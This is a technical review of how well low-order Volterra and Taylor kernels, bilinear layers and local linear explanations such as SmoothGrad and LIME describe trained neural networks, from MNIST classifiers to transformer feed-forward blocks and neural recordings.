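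Bilinear layers reduce a language model's performance only slightly. In a comparison by Pearce and colleagues, a model with SwiGLU, a gated layer common in current language models, reached the same loss (prediction error) as a bilinear one with 6% less training data. For equal training time, the losses were 1.337 and 1.336. They also converted TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, by gradually removing the activation function from its gates and training it further. This left its loss about 0.05 above that of a control. In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs (2026) trained models with 500 million parameters and found that the polynomial version needed about 4% more data. Allowing for weaknesses in the comparison, Riggs estimates that the polynomial version is between 15% worse and 10% better.

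Most current models are not built this way, which Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues name as the main limitation of their method. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) ranks interpretability among the least developed uses of tensor methods, with nearly all of the work recent. One partial way around the limitation is to fit quadratic features to the internal activity of an ordinary model. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) does this for Qwen 3.5, a widely used language model. Its features are sums of squared matches, so the region where a feature is active can be an ellipsoid or a hyperboloid, whereas a linear feature is active on one side of a plane. One feature responds to years, and another is positive on "for example" and negative on "for" in other contexts. These quadratics describe how the model's internal activity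 is distributed and are not kernels from its inputs to its outputs.

### A surrogate of order eight

*Agnostic eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Method Based on Volterra Series* (Contreras and Bocklitz, 2023) uses Volterra layers to explain ordinary classifiers. The method trains a surrogate model to reproduce a classifier's scores, which requires no labels. The surrogate passes the input through three second-order Volterra layers, then tanh, then a layer that computes each class's score as a weighted sum over positions. Because of this sum, each position's contribution to a class can be displayed in an image called a relevance map.

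Three stacked second-order layers give terms up to order 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and the tanh after them has no finite order, so the surrogate as a whole is not a low-order summary, even though each of its layers is. It can also be large. For images of bowel tissue, it has 6.4 million parameters, about nine times as many as the smaller of the two networks it imitates. The reader looks at a relevance map instead of the kernels, and each map applies to only one input.

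Contreras and Bocklitz tested the method on spectra from six species of bacteria, on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and on the tissue images. On unseen tissue images, the surrogate's scores differed from the classifiers' by 0.06 and 0.10 on average. The paper gives the same six error values for the spectra and for CIFAR-10, so at least one set of values was almost certainly copied by mistake.

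The maps did lead to one finding that doesn't depend on them. In several photographs of horses, the most relevant pixels belonged to people, and CIFAR-10 contains many pictures of riders. Contreras and Bocklitz then gave the classifier new photographs of dogs with people. It recognised the dogs when people stood beside them, but labelled some as horses when people were on top of them. This is good evidence because it comes from changing the input and observing the classifier directly, although it covers only a few images.

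One proposal is to ignore a surrogate's map for an input when the surrogate's score is far from the classifier's. This is a sensible filter, but a close score does not validate the map. When parts of an image usually occur together, a surrogate can match the classifier's score using different pixels than the classifier does.

### Recovering a known kernel

If a system is known to be second-order, one can check a recovered kernel against the true one. Goffinet, Hanks and Carlson (2026), in *HiPPO Zoo*, ran such a test with a state space model, a type of network that reads a signal step by step and keeps a fixed-length summary of the past, called the state. In their version, each number in the state is the coefficient of one polynomial, and together the polynomials approximate the recent signal. The output is

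y = β₀ + Σ βᵢsᵢ + ΣΣ βᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ

where s₁, s₂, … are the numbers in the state. Each sᵢ is a weighted sum over the past signal, so the model's second-order kernel follows directly from its coefficients:

h₂(τ, ρ) = ω(τ)ω(ρ) ΣΣ βᵢⱼPᵢ(τ)Pⱼ(ρ)

Here Pᵢ is the i-th polynomial and ω(τ) is the weight that the state gives to the signal a time τ ago.

The target was a system from Wray and Green's paper that has only a second-order kernel. The model failed to learn it with the linear terms alone but learned it accurately with the quadratic terms, and the recovered kernel matched the true one. A network with one hidden layer, given the same state, also learned the system, but more slowly and without making the kernel visible. The test favours the quadratic model because the target has exactly the form the model assumes. It confirms that training finds a second-order kernel when there is one, but does not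 show what the kernel would look like if the system also had higher orders.

The state also makes the kernel smaller. A second-order kernel over 1,000 time steps has 500,500 distinct coefficients, but one over a state of 20 numbers has only 210. This reduction depends on the kernel being smooth enough for 20 polynomials to describe.

### Cost and compressed forms

An ordinary network's second-order kernel has to be fitted, and the direct method scales badly. On MNIST, the covariance matrix for a least-squares fit has 9.5 × 10¹⁰ entries and takes up about 380 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. The time to solve the equations grows with the sixth power of the number of inputs, so doubling an image's width and height multiplies that time by 4,096. Belrose and Rigg consider second order the highest that their formulas can handle in practice. For MNIST, they finished the fit by training on random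 samples, which left visible noise in their plots of the quadratic surrogate's unexplained variance.

Compressed forms avoid storing the full matrix. The simplest is a low-rank form, which keeps only r patterns and their strengths:

xᵀQx ≈ λ₁(v₁·x)² + … + λ_r(v_r·x)²

For MNIST, ten patterns take 7,850 numbers, compared with 307,720 for the full Q. One can train the patterns directly without computing Q. A bilinear layer's kernel is similarly compact by construction, since each hidden unit adds at most two eigenvectors to it.

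The Volterra network of Yun and colleagues extends this form to every order. Its order-r term is a sum of r-th powers, γ₁(w₁·x)^r + γ₂(w₂·x)^r + …, and training sets the vectors w and the coefficients γ. Each order has its own set of vectors, and their number is fixed, whereas in Franz and Schölkopf's polynomial regression the vectors are the recorded inputs, so the model grows with the data.

On UCF101, a dataset of human action videos, the second-order version reached 86.5% accuracy with 7.7 million parameters. An earlier Volterra network reached 86.2% with 12.4 million. Adding third-order terms raised accuracy to 90.0% and the parameter count to 12.2 million. These results concern accuracy and speed. The networks stack many such layers, so their overall order is high.

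A short sum of powers works only if the kernel has a simple structure. Any second-order kernel for 784 inputs is a sum of at most 784 squares. A third-order kernel has 80,622,640 coefficients, and each cube has only 784 adjustable numbers, so a typical third-order kernel needs at least 102,835 cubes.

Another option is to describe the kernel in a basis suited to the signal. *Interpretable and Frugal Learning Systems Employing Multiresolution Pyramids and Volterra Kernels* uses wavelets, short wave patterns of different widths. Its models estimate air temperature and humidity at different heights from microwave measurements, with 528 and 384 parameters and an R² of about 0.99. Because that R² compares the estimates with the atmosphere, it shows that small Volterra models can predict well but doesn't show whether they can imitate a network.

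### What the leading eigenvectors leave out

Drawing one row of a second-order kernel's matrix as an image shows how one pixel interacts with all the others, without using eigenvectors. A digit classifier has 7,840 such images, which few people would look through. Ten eigenvectors per digit make a more manageable 100 images, but this smaller set can mislead in several ways.

Many weak patterns can together outweigh a strong one. If one eigenvalue is 10 and 700 others are 1, a plot of the eigenvalues would make the first pattern look dominant, but it accounts for only 100/800, or 12.5%, of the second-order variance on white noise. In the three-layer SVHN network, the strongest contribution for one image of a 3 came from a pattern for 9. The network still narrowly chose 3 because many small negative terms lowered the score for 9. Pearce and colleagues describe a badly drawn 5 that matched the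 positive patterns for 5, 6 and 8 about equally. The negative patterns determined the classification by lowering the other digits' scores much more than the score for 5. A display of the leading positive patterns would not explain either decision.

Eigenvectors are also always at right angles, even when the patterns that a network uses are not. Suppose an output adds the squared matches with two strokes a and b, both of length 1 and 60 degrees apart. The eigenvectors of its kernel point along a + b and a − b, with eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5. Together they describe the output exactly, but neither is one of the strokes. Pearce and colleagues warn that an eigenvector need not have a single meaning, and they expect the right angles to limit readability most when many eigenvalues are large.

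The size of an eigenvalue also does not measure how often its pattern occurs. A pattern confined to pixels that are nearly always black can have a large eigenvalue but rarely affect the output. Ranking patterns by how much they affect the output on real images would remove it from the list, but that may hide a weakness. Pearce and colleagues found such patterns at the edges of the image in a network trained without added noise. They used them to build a mask that changed only edge pixels active in fewer than 1% of the images. Adding the mask made the network misread digits.

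## How well low-order kernels match trained networks

Linear surrogates of trained networks have reproduced anywhere from less than 10% to over 99% of the output's variance. Most of the good fits are for networks with one hidden layer or for single layers of larger networks. There is less evidence for whole deep classifiers, and it is less favourable.

### One hidden layer on MNIST

Belrose and Rigg saved copies of a ReLU network with one hidden layer at intervals during its training on MNIST, and fitted a linear and a quadratic surrogate to each copy. They measured the fit on artificial digits drawn from a Gaussian mixture with the same class means and covariances as the real digits.

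In the first few hundred training steps, the FVU of both surrogates fell. Belrose and Rigg suggest that training was removing random noise left over from the initial weights. The linear FVU began to rise sharply between steps 500 and 1,000 and kept rising until about step 4,000. The quadratic FVU meanwhile stayed almost constant, so most of the variance that the linear surrogate stopped explaining was second-order. At the end of training, the quadratic surrogate still explained over 95% of the variance.

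Each step used 64 images, so step 1,000 comes just after the first full pass through the 60,000 training images. The learning rate was still rising during those 1,000 steps, and a different schedule might move the change earlier or later. When Belrose and Rigg instead measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the class probabilities of the network and the surrogate, the initial fall seen in FVU disappeared but the later rise remained.

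A quadratic fit above 95% is not very surprising for this network, which is a weighted sum of ReLU units that are active half the time. For Gaussian inputs, a quadratic explains 97% of the variance of one such unit. The result doesn't show how well a quadratic would fit a deeper network, which applies nonlinear functions to the outputs of other nonlinear functions.

How well a surrogate matches the network also depends on the test data. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, generated imitation images that matched only the means and covariances of each class and kept pixel values within the normal range. The imitation MNIST digits were clearly recognisable, and the imitation house numbers from SVHN were less so. The imitation CIFAR-10 photographs looked nothing like their classes. A surrogate fitted to Gaussian imitations therefore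 has a fair chance of matching the network on real digits but is much less likely to match it on photographs. Measuring the FVU on the real MNIST test images would show how well it matches on digits.

### Simple functions first

The rising linear FVU fits a wider body of work on the order in which networks learn. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, trained networks on two-way classification tasks, such as telling the digits 0–4 from 5–9. They then asked how much of a network's success a linear classifier could account for. If F is the network's prediction, L the linear classifier's and Y the correct label, their measure is

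μ = I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L)

Here I(F; Y) is the information that the network's prediction F provides about the label Y, and I(F; Y | L) is the information it still provides once the linear classifier's prediction L is known. If I(F; Y | L) is zero, the linear classifier accounts for all of the network's success.

Early in training, μ was close to I(F; Y). On a task that split the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five, the linear classifier accounted for 80% of the network's information when the network reached the same accuracy. A random classifier of that accuracy would have accounted for only 31%, so the overlap was specifically with a linear rule. Later, μ levelled off and did not fall, even when the network went on to fit every training example.

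The linear FVU in Belrose and Rigg's curve can therefore rise even if the network keeps its linear part, because a linear part of constant size makes up a smaller share of the variance as the rest grows. Nakkiran and colleagues also warn that the early network's decision boundary may be far from linear. Their measure concerns agreement on typical data, and a network can agree with a linear rule there while behaving quite differently elsewhere.

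Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, found that convolutional networks and vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 first classify images by their means and covariances, and only later use more complex statistics. Belrose and colleagues edited images so that each pixel's distribution matched that of another class. Between roughly step 16 and step 4,096, image classifiers tended to assign the edited images to the new class, and the effect peaked at about step 512. Early in training, networks also did well on the imitation images, but they lost this ability as training continued.

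Similarly, *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) reports that for about the first 1,000 training steps, a network learning to remove noise from CIFAR-10 photographs did equally well on Gaussian imitations of them. A linear function would behave this way, because its mean squared error depends only on the means and covariances of the data. However, equal errors do not show that the network is linear, since a nonlinear network can also happen to have equal errors on two sets of images.

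Training can also make a network more nearly linear in some directions. *Neural Expansion* (2026) measures how far one can move from an input before the cosine similarity between a first-order approximation of the last hidden layer and its true activity falls below 0.95. This distance was 0.2 to 0.4 in every direction before training, and about 1.2 along the directions of lowest curvature after training. The linear fit could still have become worse overall, because those are the most favourable directions and cosine similarity ignores errors in size.

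### MINE: networks fitted to neural recordings

MINE ("model identification of neural encoding") is a modern counterpart to Wray and Green's idea of training a network to imitate a nerve cell and then calculating the cell's kernels from the network. In *Model discovery to link neural activity to behavioral tasks*, Costabile, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2023) train a small convolutional network for each recorded neuron to predict its activity from roughly the preceding ten seconds of stimuli and behaviour. Each network has one linear convolutional layer followed by two fully connected layers, which use a smooth activation function rather than ReLU so that second derivatives exist.

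They then compute first- and second-order Taylor kernels at the average training input and measure how well each truncation reproduces the network's output. The two R² values sort neurons into three grades of complexity:

| Complexity | Linear truncation | Quadratic truncation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | R² of at least 0.8 | any |
| 1 | below 0.8 | R² of at least 0.5 |
| 2 | below 0.8 | below 0.5 |

Costabile and colleagues checked this on simulated neurons whose responses they knew. When they mixed more and more of the function tanh²(x³) into a linear response, both R² values dropped. Mixing in a rectified copy of the input, with negative values set to zero, lowered only the linear R². Mixing in the input's rate of change lowered neither, as expected, because differentiation is linear. Across 500 random mixtures, a linear response had a higher linear R² than a nonlinear one in 99% of comparisons.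 With the cutoff at 0.8, the false positive and false negative rates were both below 5%.

The linear R² detects nonlinearity well in these simulations, but it can understate how well a line could fit. It is based on the slopes at a single point, and for a tanh unit with widely spread inputs, a least-squares line fits far better than the Taylor line. MINE could therefore classify a neuron that merely saturates as nonlinear even if another linear surrogate would describe it well.

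#### Receptive fields

To test whether the kernels themselves are right, Costabile and colleagues simulated a neuron with two filters. The neuron passed one filter's output through an asymmetric curve and the other's through a symmetric curve, then added the results. The filter with the asymmetric curve should appear in the first-order kernel. The other produces an even response, so it should appear only as an eigenvector of the second-order kernel.

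When the stimulus was white noise, MINE and a direct least-squares fit of the Volterra kernels each recovered both filters almost perfectly. When the stimulus varied slowly, which is closer to what an animal experiences, MINE still worked but ordinary least squares failed. Successive values of a slow signal are nearly equal, so the data barely constrain how to divide the weight among them. Ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, did almost as well as MINE once the penalty was strong enough.

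MINE's advantage here thus seems to come largely from regularization. Its network has nearly 14,000 parameters, but penalties and a short training period leave it with fewer than 50 effective degrees of freedom. The successful ridge fits had similarly few. With small training sets, a ridge fit with a weaker penalty predicted new data better than MINE did, but its kernels were unusable.

When no single second-order expansion describes a neuron's response, MINE computes many expansions at different inputs. It then removes one term at a time and measures how much explained variance is lost. In the simulations, the inputs and products of inputs that drove a neuron consistently ranked above those that did not.

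#### Mouse and zebrafish

Costabile and colleagues applied MINE to published recordings from the cortex of 13 mice performing a visual task, with 200 components of brain activity per mouse and 22 task variables as inputs. Among the components that the networks could predict, only 3% had a linear R² below 0.8. They doubt that the cortex itself is so linear. Each component combines the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons, and averaging can hide nonlinearity in individual responses. The R² also measures how well the kernel matches the network, not the brain. A component counted as predictable if the network's predictions had a correlation of 0.1 with the recording, which is 1% of the variance, so the linear kernel may describe only a small predictable part of the activity.

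In the paper's own experiments, a laser warmed 25 zebrafish larvae in random patterns while a microscope recorded about 433,000 active neurons. The analysis kept neurons for which a model explained at least half of the variance in new data. The paper equates this threshold with a correlation of 0.5, but half the variance corresponds to a correlation of 0.71, the value in its example code. Together, MINE and a linear regression with time-shifted inputs identified about 42,000 neurons, 40% of which were found by MINE alone. The regression was less sensitive and was biased towards neurons related to behaviour over those that responded to temperature or to both.

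Some of the nonlinear neurons responded to both temperature and swimming. In several groups, swimming scaled the response to temperature up or down, like the switches that a first-order kernel cannot represent. In other groups, the two influences added together. The grades of complexity also varied with anatomy to some extent. Linear neurons were more common in the posterior and medial hindbrain, and the most complex neurons formed clusters in the habenula and the dorsal telencephalon. This suggests that the grades reflect properties of the neurons and not only accidents of fitting.

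### Deeper image classifiers

Li and colleagues trained a classifier with four convolutional layers, each followed by a sigmoid, and a final fully connected layer. It reached 98.28% accuracy on MNIST. They fitted a linear surrogate only to the first three convolutions and their sigmoids, because a linear fit to the whole classifier would have had high errors. They give no figure for those errors, but their decision is a reason to doubt that a first-order kernel can summarize an entire deep classifier well.

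Li and colleagues imitated three layers of a small network, which turn an image into ten channels of 3 by 3 values. Their surrogate does the same with ten filters of 15 by 15 pixels, and its mean squared error was 0.032. They conclude that the two behave similarly, but the error means little without the variance of the outputs. A sigmoid's output lies between 0 and 1, so its variance cannot exceed 0.25, and it reaches that value only if half the outputs are 0 and half are 1. If the error is an average over outputs, the FVU is therefore at least 0.032/0.25, or about 13%, and the surrogate's R² is at most 0.87. The R² may be much lower, since the FVU would be 32% with a variance of 0.1 and 64% with a variance of 0.05.

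Borji and Lin tested their noise templates by using them as classifiers. They assigned each test image to the digit whose template had the largest dot product with the image.

| Templates for MNIST | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Noise averages from the convolutional network | 25.8% |
| Noise averages from logistic regression | 47.6% |
| Average training image of each digit | 63.1% |
| Weights of the logistic regression | 83.8% |

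Chance is 10%. The convolutional network classified 99.2% of the test images correctly, so its templates can have agreed with it on only about a quarter of them. Some unknown part of this shortfall must come from the method rather than the network's nonlinearity, because the method also falls short on the logistic regression. The regression's scores are exactly linear in the pixels, so its weights are its complete first-order kernel. Used as templates, those weights score 83.8%, but the noise averages that should estimate them score 47.6%. This gap arises because the method uses only the winning label and has few samples for the digits that noise rarely triggers.

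With noise built from digit-like patterns, the accuracy of the convolutional network's templates rose to 35.5%. On CIFAR-10, white-noise templates were 23.7% accurate, compared with 28.7% for the average image of each class, and patterned noise did not improve accuracy. On ImageNet, where chance is 0.1%, templates from the best of seven networks were 0.18% accurate, and templates from two of the seven were below chance. A single template per class cannot account for how objects in photographs vary in position, size and colour.

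### Transformer layers

Language models allow a test closer to Belrose and Rigg's. A transformer alternates between attention, which combines information from different tokens (words or parts of words), and feed-forward blocks, which process the list of numbers representing each token. A feed-forward block is a fully connected network with one hidden layer, sometimes with gates. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (Whipp, 2026) fitted a linear surrogate by least squares to each of the twelve blocks in three small models and measured its R² on text not used in the fit.

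The R² varied widely between blocks. In GPT-2, it was 0.996 for one block and 0.22 six blocks later. Averaged over all twelve blocks, it was 0.57 for GPT-2, 0.79 for Pythia-160m and 0.59 for llama-160m. GPT-2 and Pythia-160m have the same width, depth and activation function, but their most linear blocks are in different places, so the architecture does not determine how linear a block is. The choice of text mattered less. When Whipp repeated the measurements on *Moby-Dick* and on a book of mathematical puzzles, the pattern across blocks correlated with the original at 0.95 or higher.

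The overall R² can also be high when the surrogate fits most outputs badly, because it weights outputs by their variance. Each block has 768 outputs, and in GPT-2 one of them can have a hundred times the median variance. The table compares the overall R² with the median R² of the individual outputs and with the effect on perplexity of replacing the block with the surrogate. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same uncertainty about the next token.

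| Block (numbered from 0) | Overall R² | Median R² per output | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, block 0 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 2.6 |
| GPT-2, block 1 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 1.1 |
| Pythia-160m, block 0 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 52 |
| llama-160m, block 0 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 76 |

Replacing one block of llama-160m with a surrogate that reproduced 96% of the block's variance nearly tripled the model's perplexity from its original 41. Later layers evidently depend on the missing 4%, and neither R² column predicts the increase in perplexity.

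#### Second-order terms

Whipp also added second-order terms to capture the remainder, but they raised the R² by less than 0.01 in the median block and by at most 0.13. The gain did not correlate with how much the linear surrogate had missed. A quadratic recovered most of what a line lost on MNIST, but Whipp's quadratic was much smaller. It was a rank-16 form with about 38,000 extra coefficients shared by all 768 outputs, whereas a full second-order kernel for 768 inputs has 295,296 coefficients for every output. Each of the 3,072 hidden units in a GPT-2 block can add its own pattern to the kernel, and a rank-16 form cannot represent thousands of patterns of similar strength. The experiment rules out a compact second-order summary of most of these blocks but, as Whipp also acknowledges, does not show how well a full quadratic would fit.

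#### How reliable the figures are

Fitting the surrogate by gradual training would have made the network look less linear than it is. For one GPT-2 block, a linear layer reached an R² of only 0.25 after 3,000 training steps, while the exact least-squares solution reached 0.95. Training took around 50,000 steps to match that because the inputs vary far more in some directions than in others. The error surface has no false minima, but training moves very slowly along its flat directions. Other surrogates trained step by step, including Li and colleagues', can have the same problem.

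Estimates from the exact solution are also uncertain. For one late GPT-2 block, Whipp reports values of 0.67 in the main survey, 0.74 with more text and an average of 0.43 in cross-validation. Whipp also tested two blocks of the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama and found an R² of 0.04 to 0.07, with a negative median R² per output. A least-squares line with a constant term cannot do worse than the mean if it has enough data from the same source, so the negative values suggest that there was too little text or that the fitted text differed from the test text. The larger model's blocks may well be less linear, but the difference is probably smaller than these results imply. Whipp treats them as evidence only of the direction of the difference.

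#### Replacing whole layers

*Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) covered larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, but measured only the change in perplexity when a linear surrogate replaced one feed-forward layer. In GPT-2 Large, perplexity rose by 0.4% to 3.7% across all 36 layers. In Pythia-2.8B, it rose by 1.9% to 513%, with by far the largest increase at the first layer. In the three smaller Pythia models, with five or six layers tested in each, the smallest increase in each model was between 3% and 9%, and the largest was between 29% and 118%.

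If replacing a layer with a linear surrogate barely hurts the network's performance, the layer may be nearly linear. It may also matter so little that almost any replacement would do, since a transformer adds each layer's output to a running total that still contains the earlier layers' outputs. Replacing the layer with its average output would help distinguish these explanations. If that hurts performance much more than the linear surrogate does, the surrogate captures some of how the layer's output varies with its input, and the network uses that variation.

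Balogh also trained a simple classifier to choose between the surrogate and the original layer for each token. In GPT-2 models, it could send 25% to 56% of tokens through the surrogate while raising perplexity by less than 1%. A small minority of tokens caused most of the harm, but knowing the word was not enough to identify them. Words that needed the original layer in one sample of Wikipedia articles mostly did not in another, with a correlation of 0.04 between the two. Readers therefore could not list the words for which to trust a linear surrogate for such a layer.

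Each of these surrogates describes one layer, given that layer's input. A model made of nearly linear blocks can still be far from linear from input to output, because attention multiplies quantities computed from different tokens and each layer acts on the output of the previous one.

### Removing directions from the digits

Belrose and Rigg also gave the linear surrogate for their MNIST network a stricter test, faithfulness, which concerns what happens when an input changes. The surrogate's coefficients form a 784 × 10 matrix, with one column for each digit. A singular value decomposition of this matrix gives ten perpendicular directions in pixel space, ranked by how strongly the surrogate's scores respond to them. Belrose and Rigg subtracted the leading directions from every test image and measured the original network's accuracy.

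Removing four directions brought the ReLU network's accuracy below 50%, and removing all ten brought it close to chance. The surrogate's accuracy must fall to about chance, because without those ten directions it gives every image the same scores. The ReLU network could still have used the other 774 dimensions, in which people could still read the digits, but its accuracy fell along with the surrogate's. This is good evidence that the network depends on the directions in its first-order kernel.

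The experiment is weaker evidence that the kernel reveals anything particular to this network. The network enters the least-squares formula only through the covariance of its outputs with the pixels, and a well-trained classifier's outputs closely follow the correct labels. Replacing the outputs with the labels gives an ordinary linear classifier that involves no network. That classifier's ten directions could be nearly the same as the kernel's, in which case the experiment would have found directions that matter for telling digits apart and that any network trained on MNIST might use.

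One could repeat the removal with directions from a linear classifier trained on the labels. If the network's performance fell just as much, the kernel's directions would belong mainly to the data, but if it fell clearly less, the kernel would contain information about the network itself. One could also remove the directions found for one network and test another, trained from a different starting point or with a different architecture. Ten random directions would provide a baseline, since they hold on average only 1.3% of an image's squared length and removing them should do little harm. Belrose and Rigg report none of these comparisons.

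### Adding kernels to the digits

Li and colleagues changed the images by adding patterns derived from their ten fitted filters. They wanted a small change ε to an image x that would make the surrogate's response to x + ε as large as possible. They reasoned that the response is large when the image and the filter h contain similar frequencies, and computed

ε = F⁻¹(F(h) − F(x))

where F is the Fourier transform, which splits an image into its frequencies, and F⁻¹ reverses it. But the Fourier transform of a difference is the difference of the transforms, so the formula reduces to

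ε = h − x

The change adds the kernel and subtracts the image. Li and colleagues then rescaled ε so that its values ran from 0 to 0.55. If m is the smallest value of h − x and R is the range from its smallest to its largest value, the altered image is

x + ε = (1 − 0.55/R) x + (0.55/R) h − 0.55m/R

The first term is the original digit at reduced contrast, and the last is a constant that brightens the whole picture. How much of the digit remains depends on R, and therefore on the size of the kernel's entries.

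| Kernel h | Approximate R | Contrast of the digit that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Entries close to zero | 1 | 45% |
| Random, uniform between 0 and 1 | 2 | 73% |
| Random, standard normal | 6 | 91% |

The last two rows are the controls that Li and colleagues used. They altered twelve test images, using a different kernel for each, ten fitted and two random. The fitted kernels were more likely to change the classifier's output, but two control images are too few for a reliable comparison, and the size of the kernels' weights may also bias it. The fitted kernels probably belong near the first row, since each has to turn a weighted sum of 225 pixels into a number between about 0 and 1, which requires small weights. If so, they erased more than half of the digit's contrast and turned the black background mid-grey, while the random kernels left most of the digit intact. The classifier might then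 have changed its answer more often with the fitted kernels even if their pattern were irrelevant.

A fairer control would shuffle the entries within each fitted kernel, keeping their sizes but destroying their arrangement. Setting h to zero would show how often the fading and brightening alone change the classifier's answer. With controls like these and all 10,000 test images, the experiment could show whether the first three layers' kernels predict what changes the classifier's decision.

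## Linear explanations fitted around a single input

When one linear function cannot describe a classifier on all images, a common approach is to fit a separate one for each image to be explained. Each linear function then only has to match the network near its image, where the network may be close to linear. Many of the best-known methods for explaining single predictions work this way.

### The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME

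The simplest local explanation is the gradient ∇f(x₀), which contains the output's slope with respect to each input variable at x₀. The linear surrogate is f(x₀) + ∇f(x₀)·(x − x₀), so the gradient is the first-order kernel of the Taylor expansion around x₀.

The slope at one point can be unrepresentative of how a function changes over a wider range. The function f(x) = x + 0.1 sin(50x) is a straight line with a small ripple. Its slope is 6 at x = 0 and −4 at x = 0.063, but over longer stretches it rises by about 1 per unit of x.

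SmoothGrad reduces this problem by averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the input. The noise is usually Gaussian, with a standard deviation σ that the user chooses. With Gaussian noise, the average gradient is the least-squares kernel for a Gaussian cloud of inputs centred on x₀. For the rippled line at zero, this kernel equals 1 + 5e^(−(50σ)²/2), which is 5.4 when σ = 0.01 and 1.0 when σ = 0.1.

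LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, needs only the network's outputs. It makes altered copies of the input, runs the network on each, and fits a linear function g by minimising

Σ π(x) (f(x) − g(x))² + a penalty for complexity

where the weight π(x) is larger for copies closer to x₀. Weighting the nearby copies more heavily has the same effect as drawing them more often. Apart from the penalty, LIME's coefficients are therefore also a least-squares kernel, with an input distribution concentrated around x₀.

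*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) introduces C-LIME, a simplified LIME that draws samples from a Gaussian around x₀, weights them equally and has no penalty. The paper proves that C-LIME and SmoothGrad both return the least-squares kernel when they use the same Gaussian and unlimited samples. Any difference between them under the same noise is therefore sampling error. On three small networks with 2, 11 and 15 inputs, the two explanations nearly coincided after about 100 samples. The theorem does not cover standard LIME, which first converts the inputs into binary features.

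### Linear regions of ReLU networks

Each unit in a ReLU network is linear on either side of its corner, so the whole network is linear across any region of inputs where no unit switches on or off. Within that region, the gradient gives the exact effect of any change to the input.

But the gradient does not show where the region ends. In a network with one hidden layer, the nearest point at which unit j switches is |wⱼ·x₀ + bⱼ| ÷ ‖wⱼ‖ from x₀, where ‖wⱼ‖ is the length of the unit's weight vector. If 100 units have distances distributed like the absolute values of independent standard normal variables, about half of the distances exceed 0.67, but the smallest, which is the distance to the region's nearest edge, averages only about 0.01.

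Crossing one boundary changes the kernel by one unit's contribution, so in a wide network the gradient may remain a fair approximation for some distance beyond it. This is not guaranteed, however. For example, the function 10·ReLU(x − 0.01) has a gradient of 0 at x = 0 but a slope of 10 for x > 0.01.

### Choosing the size of the neighbourhood

If the second derivative of a smooth function of one variable never exceeds M in size, the linear Taylor surrogate's error is at most ½Mr² at distance r from the expansion point. For tanh(u + 0.5), M is 0.77. Raising u from 0 to 0.1 changes the output of the surrogate expanded at u = 0 by 0.079, with an error of at most 0.004. Raising u to 1 changes it by 0.786, with an error of up to 0.385. Halving the neighbourhood's radius cuts the error bound to a quarter, but the surrogate then covers only half the range.

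A good fit alone is not enough to identify the right size. The table shows least-squares fits to the rippled line, using Gaussian inputs around zero.

| Standard deviation of the inputs | Slope | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 5.41 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.995 |

The narrowest and widest neighbourhoods both give nearly perfect fits, but the slope is about 6 in the narrowest and about 1 in the widest. The steeper slope describes the ripple, so it suits a question about changing x by 0.001. The gentler slope is the one needed for a change of 1, because it describes the trend.

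Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) show in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight popular explanation methods, including the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, are all linear fits that differ only in the neighbourhood they fit over and the kind of error they minimise. They also prove, in their "no free lunch" theorem, that however well a linear explanation fits around x₀, there is another neighbourhood where its worst error is at least d, the smallest worst-case error that any linear function can achieve over all possible inputs. This is because every linear function has an error of at least d at some input, so one can choose a neighbourhood that includes that input.

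The theorem shows that no linear explanation of a nonlinear network can be accurate in every neighbourhood. It does not determine how accurate an explanation can be in the neighbourhood that matters to the user, and the neighbourhood where the explanation fails may be far from any realistic input. If the network is exactly linear, d is zero and the theorem imposes no limit.

Small neighbourhoods can also make explanations unstable. Agarwal and colleagues show that, as x₀ moves, SmoothGrad's output changes at a rate no greater than a constant times the network's steepest slope divided by σ. Halving σ therefore doubles the bound on how much the explanation can differ between two similar inputs. They give the constant as ½, which is too small, because for |x|, whose steepest slope is 1, SmoothGrad's output changes at a rate of 0.80/σ at zero.

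The effect on the number of samples needed is less clear. *GLIME* (2023) derives a number of samples that is enough for LIME to converge. This bound contains the factor e^(4/σ²), where σ is now the width of LIME's weighting. The factor rises from about 55 at σ = 1 to about nine million at σ = 0.5. But such a bound may greatly overstate the number needed. Agarwal and colleagues' bound for C-LIME also grows as the noise shrinks, yet in their experiments less noise led to faster convergence.

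### LIME on tables of numbers

When the inputs are a table of numerical variables, standard LIME divides each variable's range into bins, by default at the quartiles of the training data. For each altered copy, it records a 1 for every variable that is still in its original bin and a 0 for every other variable, then fits a linear function to these ones and zeros. Each coefficient therefore estimates the effect of being in the original bin compared with being outside it, rather than a slope.

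Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, calculated what LIME returns when the model itself is linear, f(x) = a·x + b. They assumed Gaussian sampling and no complexity penalty. With unlimited copies, the coefficient of variable j is

βⱼ = −aⱼθⱼ ÷ (αⱼ(1 − αⱼ))

where αⱼ is the weighted share of copies in the original bin, and θⱼ depends on where the bin's edges lie relative to the weighted copies. The formula simplifies to aⱼ times the difference between the average of xⱼ inside the bin and its average outside.

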